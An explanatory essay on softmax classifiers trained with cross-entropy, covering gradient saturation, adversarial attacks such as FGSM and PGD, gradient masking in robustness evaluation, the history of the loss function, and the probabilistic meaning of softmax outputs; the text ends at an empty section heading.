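# Gradient Saturation and Adversarial Vulnerability in Softmax Classifiers Trained with Cross-Entropy

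## Background: classifiers, softmax, cross-entropy and adversarial examples

A neural classifier is a function with adjustable parameters that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. In most classifiers the last step is the softmax, which turns the network's raw class scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the correct class receives a probability near one. As the network grows confident in the correct answers, the gradient of this loss (the derivatives that measure how the loss responds to small changes) shrinks towards zero, which is called saturation. These classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the network err. The most common way to find such inputs is to follow the gradient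 of the same cross-entropy loss. When the network is saturated, an attacker therefore has very little gradient to follow, whether or not adversarial examples lie close by.

### One image, from pixels to loss

In the simplest classifier with a softmax layer, softmax regression, each class score is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant, the bias. An online textbook chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, illustrates this with a 2 × 2 image whose four pixel values enter three such sums, one per class. Suppose that the image shows a cat, that its pixel values are 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and that training has produced these weights:

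| Class | Weights on the four pixels | Bias | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3, −1, 2, 0 | −0.4 | 3 |
| dog | 1, 2, 0, 1 | −0.6 | 1 |
| frog | −1, 1, −1, 1 | −0.2 | −1 |

The raw scores in the last column are the logits, written $z$. For the cat, the logit is 2.4 − 0.2 + 1.2 + 0 − 0.4 = 3. The last layer of a deep network computes logits the same way, but its inputs are features that earlier layers computed from the pixels.

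The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, in this case cat. The logit margin, meaning the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, is 3 − 1 = 2. The softmax then exponentiates each of the $K$ logits and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.72 and 0.37, so the probabilities are 0.867 for cat, 0.117 for dog and 0.016 for frog. A larger logit always gives a larger probability, so the softmax never changes which class ranks first.

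For an input whose correct class is $y$, the cross-entropy is

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

With natural logarithms, the loss on the cat image is 0.143. If the correct label were dog, the same logits would give a loss of 2.143. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech give an example in which the classifier mislabels a cat, with logits of 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. The logit margin is −1.9, the softmax probability for cat is 0.13, and the cross-entropy is about 2.04.

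A temperature $T$ is a positive number that divides all the logits before the softmax, so that $p_i$ becomes proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. At $T = 2$ the probabilities for the 2 × 2 image soften to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At $T = 0.5$ they sharpen, and the cat's probability rises to 0.982. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.01 is the same as multiplying them by 100.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

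*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial examples", though researchers had fooled linear spam filters in a similar way by 2004. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a formal definition. If a network classifies an input $x$ correctly, an adversarial example is another valid input that is at most a distance $\epsilon$ from $x$, called the perturbation budget, and that the network assigns to a different class. Distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel value (the maximum norm) or the Euclidean distance. Under the maximum norm, common budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST.

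Whether an adversarial example exists depends on the input margin, the distance from $x$ to the nearest point that the network classifies differently. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong class, but they used an approximation because the exact minimum is hard to compute in a deep network. It is easy to compute in the 2 × 2 classifier. The weights for cat minus those for dog are 2, −3, 2 and −1, so moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the unfavourable direction lowers the cat's lead by $(2+3+2+1)\epsilon = 8\epsilon$. The lead is 2, so it reaches zero at $\epsilon = 0.25$. The same calculation for frog gives 0.4. The input margin is the smaller of the two, 0.25, so no attack with a budget of 0.2 can succeed, but one with a budget of 0.3 can.

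Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In the 2025 taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and typically can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. White-box access is a strong assumption, which evaluators make to test a system against the worst case. It also lets the attacker compute the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, which most attacks rely on.

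### Following the gradient

For cross-entropy the input gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual logits, in which each weight is that class's probability minus its label (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others):

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

For the cat image, it is (−0.298, 0.384, −0.282, 0.133). Darkening the first and third pixels raises the loss, and so does brightening the second and fourth.

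Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. They replaced the loss $L$ by its linear approximation around $x$. If no pixel may move by more than $\epsilon$, the change that raises a linear function most moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its derivative:

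$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the cat image becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7). Its logits are now 1.2 for cat, 1.6 for dog and 0.2 for frog, so the prediction changes to dog.

A change of 0.3 is large in a four-pixel image, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the same change to each input has a greater effect on a linear score as the number of inputs grows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If the weight differences kept the average size they have in the example, a logit margin of 2 would disappear at a budget of about 0.0003, roughly a twelfth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. In their experiments, a perturbation of 0.007 per pixel value made GoogLeNet, an image classifier, classify a panda as a gibbon. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, they raised the error rate of a plain softmax classifier to 99.9%.

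In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it in a form equivalent to

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \eta\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection that brings the result back inside the budget. Under the maximum norm the projection simply clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The attack often starts from a random point inside the budget, and evaluators may repeat it from several.

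An attack's loss is the function $L$ that it maximises. It need not be the training loss, but cross-entropy remains the usual choice, and *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes it as typical for PGD. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with this loss from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final loss values clustered tightly, without outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also conceded that one can never be certain that a given attack has found the worst example.

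In adversarial training, an attack such as PGD alters the training inputs within the budget, and the network learns to classify the altered inputs correctly. Mądry and colleagues express this as $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\,[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)]$, where $\delta$ ranges over all changes the budget allows and $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters.

### Shifting and scaling the logits

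Adding the same constant $k$ to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^k$, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities, the loss and its gradient stay the same. For example, logits of 13, 11 and 9 give the same probabilities as 3, 1 and −1. Multiplying every logit by a positive factor $\alpha$ raises the ratio between two probabilities, $e^{z_i - z_j}$, to the power $\alpha$. Neither operation changes the predicted class, which depends only on which logit is largest. In the 2 × 2 classifier the result is as follows.

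| Factor | Logits | Probability of dog | Largest entry of the input gradient | Predicted class | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.245 | 0.46 | cat | 0.25 |
| 1 | 3, 1, −1 | 0.117 | 0.38 | cat | 0.25 |
| 10 | 30, 10, −10 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | cat | 0.25 |
| 100 | 300, 100, −100 | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁸⁵ | cat | 0.25 |

The last column holds for any network. A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two largest logits are equal. Multiplying a trained network's logits by 100 keeps equal logits equal, so it doesn't move any boundary. Every input keeps its margin, and every adversarial example remains adversarial.

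The attacker's gradient, however, does change. Its direction shifts slightly, because frog still contributes a little at a factor of 1 and only dog counts at 100. The collapse in its size is far more important. In exact arithmetic this would not affect the fast gradient sign method, which uses only the gradient's signs, and the signs in this example stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, 4 × 10⁻⁸⁵ becomes zero, the sign of zero is zero, and the attack returns the original image. Yu (2025) analyzes this kind of rounding and underflow in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, and *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a paper on voting and adversarial machine learning, attributes zero gradients at the softmax layer to the same errors.

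Croce and Hein showed this effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier published by Atzmon and colleagues in 2019. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, on the original network and on copies with logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero at the correctly classified images, and the attack achieved almost nothing. Dividing the logits was enough to make the same attack far more effective, even though it doesn't change the network's decisions.

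### True and measured robustness

Evaluators normally report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after an attack. True robustness is the share that it would classify correctly under every change within the budget. Measured robust accuracy is never lower than true robustness, because every adversarial example an attack finds is real, but the attack may fail on an input for which one exists.

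The gap can be wide. To narrow it, Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and counted an input as robust only if the network classified it correctly under all four. Two are improved versions of PGD with different attack losses, a third searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. The Atzmon network classified 81.30% of unaltered test images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% under the improved PGD with cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under the full set. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so their own evaluation had overstated robustness only slightly. Across 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy in all but one case, and by more than ten percentage points in 13. AutoAttack has since become the standard test, though the robust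 accuracy it measures is still an upper bound on the true value.

Gradient masking occurs when a network has adversarial examples but its gradients stall or misdirect attacks searching for them. NIST describes a history of defences that looked sound under weak attacks until stronger ones broke them. Several of those defences relied on gradient masking.

High robust accuracy under a cross-entropy attack therefore has two possible explanations, which require different evidence. The decision boundaries may be far from the data, which is a property of the network alone, or they may be close and the attack may have failed to reach them, which also depends on the attack. Saturation can make an attack fail without moving the boundaries, as happens when a trained network's logits are multiplied by 100. It could move the boundaries only during training, when a shrinking gradient influences which parameters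 the network learns. The scaling argument therefore covers only networks that have finished training, because a network trained from the start with logits 100 times larger may learn different boundaries.

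## Why softmax with cross-entropy became the standard output layer

Since a shrinking gradient can influence which boundaries a network learns, it matters at which point in training the gradient shrinks. That depends on the output layer and the loss together. In the mid-1980s the usual choice was a separate logistic unit for each class, trained with the squared error. A logistic unit, or sigmoid unit, turns its own logit into a number between 0 and 1 without reference to the other classes:

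$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used logistic units in most of their experiments in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986). Their chapter helped popularize backpropagation, which computes the loss gradient for every weight by working backwards from the output.

### Why a confidently wrong unit barely learned

Let the unit's target $t$ be 1 if the input belongs to the class and 0 if it doesn't. The squared error is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(p-t)^2$. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to the logit is the error multiplied by the slope of the logistic function, which is $p(1-p)$:

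$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial z} = (p-t)\,p(1-p)$$

The slope peaks at 0.25, when $p = 0.5$, and falls towards zero at both ends. It is as small for a confidently wrong unit as for a confidently right one. For example, a unit with target 1 and a logit of −5 outputs 0.0067, an error of 0.993, which is almost the largest possible. But the slope is only 0.0066, so the gradient is also about 0.0066. Cross-entropy gives the same unit a gradient of 0.993, 150 times larger.

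| Logit (target 1) | Output $p$ | Gradient size, squared error | Gradient size, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 1.000 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.092 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.013 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.00004 | 0.0067 |

If the logit moves independently, in very small steps, at a speed equal to the size of the gradient, climbing from −5 to 0 takes about 6 units of training time under cross-entropy and 166 under squared error. Climbing from −10 to 0 takes 11 units under cross-entropy and about 22,000 under squared error.

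Rumelhart and colleagues knew about the slope factor and considered it an advantage. It concentrates weight changes on units near the middle of their range, which are "not yet committed to being either on or off", and they believed this made learning more stable. They also pointed out that a logistic unit reaches exactly 0 or 1 only with infinitely large weights, so they typically set the targets to 0.1 and 0.9. A target of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of about 2.2. The loss rises again beyond that point, so these targets also kept the output units out of the flat part of the curve.

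### How the logarithm cancels the slope

For a single logistic unit with output $p$ and target $t$, the cross-entropy is $-t\log p-(1-t)\log(1-p)$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $(p-t)/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. Multiplying this by the slope of the logistic function, $p(1-p)$, gives the derivative with respect to the unit's input, $p-t$.

The softmax works the same way, except that every logit now affects every probability. Write $S=\sum_k e^{z_k}$, so that $p_i=e^{z_i}/S$. The quotient rule gives one result for a class's own logit and another for the logit of a different class:

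$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_i}=\frac{e^{z_i}S-e^{2z_i}}{S^2}=p_i(1-p_i),\qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j}=-\frac{e^{z_i}e^{z_j}}{S^2}=-p_ip_j \quad (j\neq i)$$

With $\delta_{ij}$ equal to 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, both cases fit into one expression, the softmax Jacobian:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j}=p_i(\delta_{ij}-p_j)$$

Every entry contains the factor $p_i$. If the correct class $y$ has a tiny probability, then no change in any logit moves that probability much. The cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, has the derivative $-1/p_y$ with respect to that probability, which is large exactly when $p_y$ is tiny. The product of the two is

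$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_j}=-\frac{1}{p_y}\,p_y(\delta_{yj}-p_j)=p_j-\delta_{yj}$$

This is the probability minus the label, the same weight that each logit's gradient carries in the input gradient.

Suppose the label of the 2 × 2 image from the background section is frog, so the classifier is confidently wrong. The cross-entropy gradient on the logits for cat, dog and frog is (0.867, 0.117, −0.984). A training step moves each logit against its gradient, so frog rises and the other two fall. If squared error replaces cross-entropy after the same softmax, the gradient is (0.102, −0.074, −0.028). This gradient is much smaller, and a step against it raises dog's logit faster than frog's, because splitting the probability between two wrong classes lowers the sum of squares.

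With cross-entropy, the gradient therefore saturates on right answers but not on wrong ones. The absolute values of its entries with respect to the logits add up to $2(1-p_y)$, which approaches 2 as the correct class's probability $p_y$ approaches 0, and 0 as $p_y$ approaches 1. With the example's logits multiplied by ten, the gradient is about (1, 0, −1) if the label is frog, but no entry is larger in magnitude than about 2 × 10⁻⁹ if the label is cat. This suits training, which needs to correct errors, but a gradient-based attack normally starts from a correctly classified input, where the gradient is weakest.

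### From separate units to the softmax

The case for a logarithmic loss began with interpreting a network's outputs as probabilities. In *Supervised Learning of Probability Distributions by Neural Networks*, Baum and Wilczek (1988) used the example of medical diagnosis, with symptoms as inputs and one output per disease. They proposed treating each output as the probability of that disease and choosing the weights that make the recorded diagnoses most likely. For fully diagnosed cases, this amounts to minimising the cross-entropy of each unit separately. They also expected faster learning but reported no experiments.

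Baum and Wilczek's argument about learning concerned examples that the network already classifies fairly well. On these examples, the derivative of squared error with respect to the output approaches zero, while the derivative of the logarithm stays near 1. Once the slope of the logistic function is included, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks in proportion to the remaining error, and the squared-error gradient in proportion to its square. At a logit of 5, in the last row of the table, the cross-entropy gradient is still 0.0067, while the squared-error gradient is only 0.00004. Cross-entropy therefore also saturates on correct answers, but later. Baum and Wilczek also saw it as a way to stop rounding targets to values such as 0.8 and 0.2, since a network could now converge to probabilities near 1. This change also removed the finite optimum that had limited the size of the logits.

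Hinton's survey *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, first issued as a technical report in 1987, discusses output units that are confidently wrong. When the output of a unit that should be at 1 rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the squared difference falls by only 0.002, but the cross-entropy, in natural logarithms, falls by 2.3. Hinton credited Steven Nowlan with the observation that the slope of the unit's activation function cancels out of the cross-entropy gradient. Squared error is still the maximum-likelihood choice if the outputs are the centres of Gaussian distributions, so Hinton did not reject it in general.

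Solla, Levin and Fleisher (1988), in *Accelerated Learning in Layered Neural Networks*, derived the same cancellation and measured its effect. They trained small networks to decide whether a ten-bit string contained two or three blocks of ones, using 100 of the 792 such strings and the same random initial weights for both losses. They also varied how many neighbouring inputs each hidden unit received. The table gives averages over successful runs.

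| Inputs per hidden unit | Presentations of the training set, squared error | Presentations, cross-entropy | Correct on new strings, squared error | Correct on new strings, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 339 | 84 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1,995 | 593 | 95% | 91% |
| 4 | 2,077 | 269 | 90% | 81% |
| 5 | 2,161 | 225 | 73% | 74% |
| 6 | 2,147 | 189 | 68% | 68% |

In successful runs, cross-entropy was three to eleven times faster than squared error, even though it needed a smaller step size to avoid oscillating. It did not improve accuracy on new strings, and with four inputs per unit it was nine points worse. When Solla and colleagues averaged over all runs for the two-input network, the learning times were almost equal, at 1,447 and 1,445 presentations, although squared error got trapped in poor solutions more often.

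These papers all used separate logistic units, whose outputs need not sum to one. John Bridle, a speech researcher at Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, addressed this in two papers from 1989 and 1990. *Probabilistic Interpretation of Feedforward Classification Network Outputs* (1990) proposed replacing squared error with a probability-based score, and separate logistic functions with a normalised exponential. In *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, Bridle explained that he called the function "softmax" because it is a smooth version of picking the largest value. The paper derived the output-minus-target gradient and concluded that the softmax and the logarithmic score are "natural partners".

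Bridle was mainly interested in a link to speech recognition, where the standard tool was the hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences. Engineers usually fitted a separate model for each word, using only examples of that word. Some had begun to train the models jointly to tell words apart, by maximising the mutual information between the recordings and the correct words. Bridle showed that minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to this method if the class frequencies are fixed. On a ten-class problem built from measurements of vowel sounds, joint training raised the accuracy of a simple Gaussian classifier on unseen data from 68% to 78%. The baseline fitted each class separately, so the result supports joint training but doesn't show that cross-entropy is better than squared error.

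Some researchers initially had doubts about the new layer. In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, Denker and LeCun of AT&T Bell Laboratories reported "numerous difficulties" training a digit recogniser with a built-in softmax. They preferred to train the network without it and then convert the outputs to probabilities using a separate set of examples. They still called the softmax scheme highly useful and derived a generalised form of it as an approximation to their own method.

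### Convexity, software and language models

Another argument for cross-entropy concerned the shape of the loss. In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (1995), Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved that training one logistic unit with $d$ weights on $n$ examples can produce $\lfloor n/d\rfloor^d$ separate local minima under squared error. In one illustration, ten examples and two weights produced 25. With cross-entropy, the loss of such a unit is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Squared error has misleading minima only when the unit cannot fit all the examples exactly. But it also flattens out wherever the unit is confidently wrong, and Auer and colleagues noted that gradient descent may have trouble leaving such regions.

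Convexity carries over to the softmax. Along any direction $v$ in the space of logits, the second derivative of the cross-entropy is

$$\sum_i p_i v_i^2-\Big(\sum_i p_i v_i\Big)^2$$

This is the variance of the numbers $v_i$ under the probabilities $p_i$, so it cannot be negative, and the loss is convex in the logits. The logits are linear in the last layer's weights, so the loss is also convex in those weights when the earlier layers are fixed. This covers softmax regression and training only the last layer on fixed features. Most modern classifiers are deep networks whose earlier layers are trained too, and their loss is not convex in the full set of weights.

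The pairing is also easy to compute reliably. With logits of 300, 100 and −100, a naive program overflows because $e^{300}$ is far beyond the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold. Adding a constant to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities, so software can first subtract the largest logit, which leaves 0, −200 and −400. If the second class is correct, however, its probability, $e^{-200}$, still rounds to zero, and the loss, its negative logarithm, becomes infinite. Deep learning libraries avoid this by computing the logarithm and the softmax in a single operation on the logits, which gives a loss of 200 and a gradient on the logits of (1, −1, 0). If the first class is correct, even this operation returns a loss and gradient of exactly zero, because the true values are too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent.

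Hui and Belkin noted in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (2020) that cross-entropy was by then the default for classification in widely used software for text, speech and images. Language models use the same output layer. Their classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the correct class is the token that comes next in the training text. The network produces one logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the gradient is again probability minus label.

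### Whether it deserved to win

Part of the case for cross-entropy is that it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true class probabilities minimise it on average. Squared error is one too, so the choice between them has to rest on how well networks learn, which depends heavily on the output layer. When squared error is applied to the outputs of a logistic function or softmax, its gradient includes the slope of that function, which can be close to zero even on confident errors. A network that applies squared error directly to its logits doesn't have this slope factor. The gradient on each logit is then $z-t$, which has the same form as the cross-entropy gradient, probability minus label, and is large on confident errors.

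Golik, Doetsch and Ney (2013), in *Cross-Entropy vs. Squared Error Training*, used a softmax output with both losses. Their speech recogniser was trained on 50 hours of English speech and had 4,500 output classes, and their handwriting recogniser had 79. They tuned the settings for squared error separately, so that choices made for cross-entropy would not put it at a disadvantage. The table shows the percentage of words each system got wrong on the evaluation data.

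| Task | Cross-entropy from random weights | Squared error from random weights | Squared error after cross-entropy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 30.9 | 47.4 | 30.5 |
| Handwriting | 22.7 | 24.4 | 21.9 |

When training started from random weights, squared error did far worse than cross-entropy on speech and moderately worse on handwriting, where it also needed 25 passes through the data instead of 5. Golik and colleagues plotted the gradients and found that many misclassified examples had tiny ones, as expected from the slope factor. When they applied squared error to a network that had already finished training with cross-entropy, the results improved slightly, while further cross-entropy training brought no such gain. The improvements are small and reported without error bars, but they fit the explanation that squared error with a softmax has trouble escaping from bad starting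 points, even though its optimum is good.

Removing the softmax does not always help. *Be Careful What You Backpropagate* (Oland et al., 2017) expected linear outputs to improve a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, but the softmax did clearly better. The paper attributes this to the exponential, which it says magnifies large errors and so allows larger steps towards a minimum. However, no entry of the softmax gradient can exceed 1 in size, while the error of a linear output has no limit. For the 2 × 2 image with the label frog, squared error on the raw logits of 3, 1 and −1 gives a gradient of (3, 1, −2), larger than the softmax's (0.867, 0.117, −0.984). The exponential instead changes the balance between the wrong classes. Cat receives three times as much correction as dog with linear outputs, and more than seven times as much with the softmax.

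Linear outputs also differ when the prediction is already correct. If the label is cat, the gradient is (2, 1, −1), so a training step lowers the cat logit from 3 towards its target of 1. Cross-entropy never lowers the correct class's logit in this way.

Hui and Belkin ran the broadest of these comparisons. They tested ten network designs for text, speech and images, and averaged each result over five random starts. When training with squared error, they removed the softmax because it seemed to hinder learning. Apart from the learning rate, they kept settings that other researchers had chosen for cross-entropy. Tasks with many classes also needed a change to the loss. With 1,000 classes, 999 of the 1,000 terms in the squared error pull a logit towards zero, so they raised the correct class's target from 1 to 30 and gave its term 15 times the weight.

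Squared error was at least as accurate in 22 of 28 tasks. These are some of the results:

| Task and network | Measure | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC), LSTM+CNN | accuracy | 73.2% | 69.4% |
| Predicting text (text8), Transformer-XL | accuracy | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| Predicting text (enwik8), Transformer-XL | accuracy | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| Speech (Librispeech), VGG+BLSTM | word errors | 9.8% | 10.6% |
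| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | accuracy | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | accuracy | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | accuracy | 74.6% | 77.0% |

The count of 22 overstates the advantage somewhat, since at least five of those tasks were ties to the first decimal. The paraphrase and EfficientNet results point in opposite directions, and both differences are much larger than the variation between random starts. Squared error sometimes needed more training on the 1,000-class tasks. With the number of training passes held equal, its word error rate on Librispeech rose from 9.8% to 10.3%, still below cross-entropy's. All of these results measure accuracy on unaltered inputs, not adversarial robustness.

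These networks date from 2020 or earlier, and the two text-prediction results are mixed, so the study doesn't settle which loss would be better for a current large model. It does show that the standard layer's position isn't due to consistently higher accuracy. Hui and Belkin found the reasons for its dominance "not entirely clear". The early papers suggest one reason, which is that cross-entropy solved a problem with the outputs they used, which were confined between 0 and 1. Linear outputs with squared error avoided the same problem but did not provide the probabilities that Bridle and the others wanted.

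### Slow progress on right answers

The cancellation doesn't make cross-entropy fast everywhere. Consider again a single logistic unit with target 1 whose logit moves freely, now starting from 0. Under cross-entropy the logit $z$ at time $\tau$ satisfies

$$\frac{dz}{d\tau}=1-p=\frac{1}{1+e^{z}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad z+e^{z}=\tau+1$$

Under cross-entropy, the logit at large times $\tau$ is roughly $\log\tau$, and the loss is roughly $1/\tau$. After 100 units of time the logit is 4.6 and the output is 0.01 short of 1. After 10,000 units the logit has only doubled, to 9.2. Squared error on the same logistic unit is even slower, with a shortfall of 0.08 at time 100 and 0.007 at time 10,000. A linear output under squared error covers 99% of the distance to its target in 4.6 units, because its target is finite.

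This slowness has little effect on accuracy, since the prediction is correct as soon as the logit is positive. But with a target of exactly 1, no finite logit minimizes the cross-entropy, so training keeps increasing the logit long after the prediction is correct, even as the gradient shrinks.

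## What softmax outputs mean as probabilities

Softmax ensures only that its outputs are positive and sum to one. As a logit grows, the output for its class approaches 1, but an output near 1 doesn't mean the prediction is almost certain to be right. Whether 99 in 100 predictions with an output of 0.99 are correct depends on the logits, the training that produced them and the inputs the network receives.

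### Deriving the softmax

One derivation starts from Bayes' rule. Suppose that class $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data and that its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_k$. Suppose also that all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so that they have the same shape and differ only in location. The density of class $k$ is then proportional to

$$g_k(x)=\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12(x-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_k)\big)$$

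With two classes, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(1\mid x)=\frac{\pi_1g_1(x)}{\pi_1g_1(x)+\pi_2g_2(x)}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},\qquad a=\log\frac{\pi_1g_1(x)}{\pi_2g_2(x)}$$

Both densities contain the term $-\tfrac12x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$ in the exponent, and it cancels in the ratio. This leaves

$$a=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top\Sigma^{-1}x-\tfrac12\big(\mu_1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_1-\mu_2^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_2\big)+\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}$$

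If the features $x$ in each class $k$ are Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, the quadratic terms cancel in the log-odds between two classes. The log-odds are then a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the class probability is their logistic function. With more classes, the same cancellation gives a softmax over the logits $z_k=\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}x-\tfrac12\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k+\log\pi_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the prior probability of class $k$. If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms remain and the logits are no longer linear in $x$. In a deep network, these assumptions would have to hold for the features that enter the last layer, and ordinary training does not enforce them.

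Another derivation takes the logits as given and asks for the least committed distribution that still favours high ones. Cho (2025), in *Softmax forever, or why I like softmax*, describes it as maximising a weighted sum of the expected logit and the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities $q_k$ and a temperature $T$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_kq_kz_k-T\sum_kq_k\log q_k$$

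subject to $\sum_kq_k=1$. Setting the derivative with respect to $q_k$ to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, gives $z_k-T(\log q_k+1)+\lambda=0$, so $q_k$ is proportional to $e^{z_k/T}$. In the 2 × 2 image classifier from the background section, the softmax probabilities have an expected logit of 2.70 and an entropy of 0.441. Probabilities of 0.851 for cat and 0.149 for dog have the same expected logit but an entropy of only 0.421. As Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point out, this is the Boltzmann–Gibbs distribution of statistical physics, with each class as a state whose energy is minus its logit. The derivation assumes that the expected logit is the right quantity to hold fixed, and it doesn't explain where good logits come from.

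The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same form in 1959 from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. Each option then has a positive weight $v_k$, and its probability is its share of the total weight. Setting $z_k=\log v_k$ gives the softmax. In the 2 × 2 classifier, the odds of cat against dog are $e^{2}$, or about 7.4 to 1, whether or not frog is a class. The axiom is doubtful when options resemble one another. Adding a class "kitten" with the same logit as "cat" would lower dog's probability from 0.117 to 0.063, although the image is no less likely to show a dog. A network trained with the extra class could avoid this by learning different logits.

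Softmax can produce any set of positive probabilities, because any such set is the softmax of its own logarithms. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore represent the true class probabilities, provided none is zero. We still need to show that training moves the network's outputs toward them.

### Why the true probabilities minimise the expected loss

Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, proved that squared error and cross-entropy both have this property when each class has a separate output. They gave only a maximum-likelihood argument for the softmax, but a direct proof is short.

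Fix an input $x$. Let $q_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ given $x$, and $p_k$ the network's output. The label is $k$ with probability $q_k$, so the expected cross-entropy is

$$-\sum_kq_k\log p_k=-\sum_kq_k\log q_k+\sum_kq_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true probabilities, which the network can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Since $\log t\le t-1$, with equality only at $t=1$,

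$$-\sum_kq_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}=\sum_kq_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}\le\sum_kq_k\Big(\frac{p_k}{q_k}-1\Big)\le 0$$

where the sums run over the classes with $q_k>0$. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if $p_k=q_k$ for every class. Averaging over all inputs, the expected loss is smallest when the outputs equal the true conditional probabilities wherever inputs occur.

Suppose that images with the pixel values of the 2 × 2 example show a cat 70% of the time, a dog 20% and a frog 10%. The outputs 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 then give an average cross-entropy of 0.943, compared with 0.802 for the true probabilities. The expected gradient on each logit is $p_k-q_k$, so training would lower the cat logit and raise the other two. When classes overlap like this, the logit differences that minimize the loss are finite, and the output shouldn't saturate. Saturation is correct if the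 input completely determines the label, because the true probability is then 1.

### What the guarantee requires

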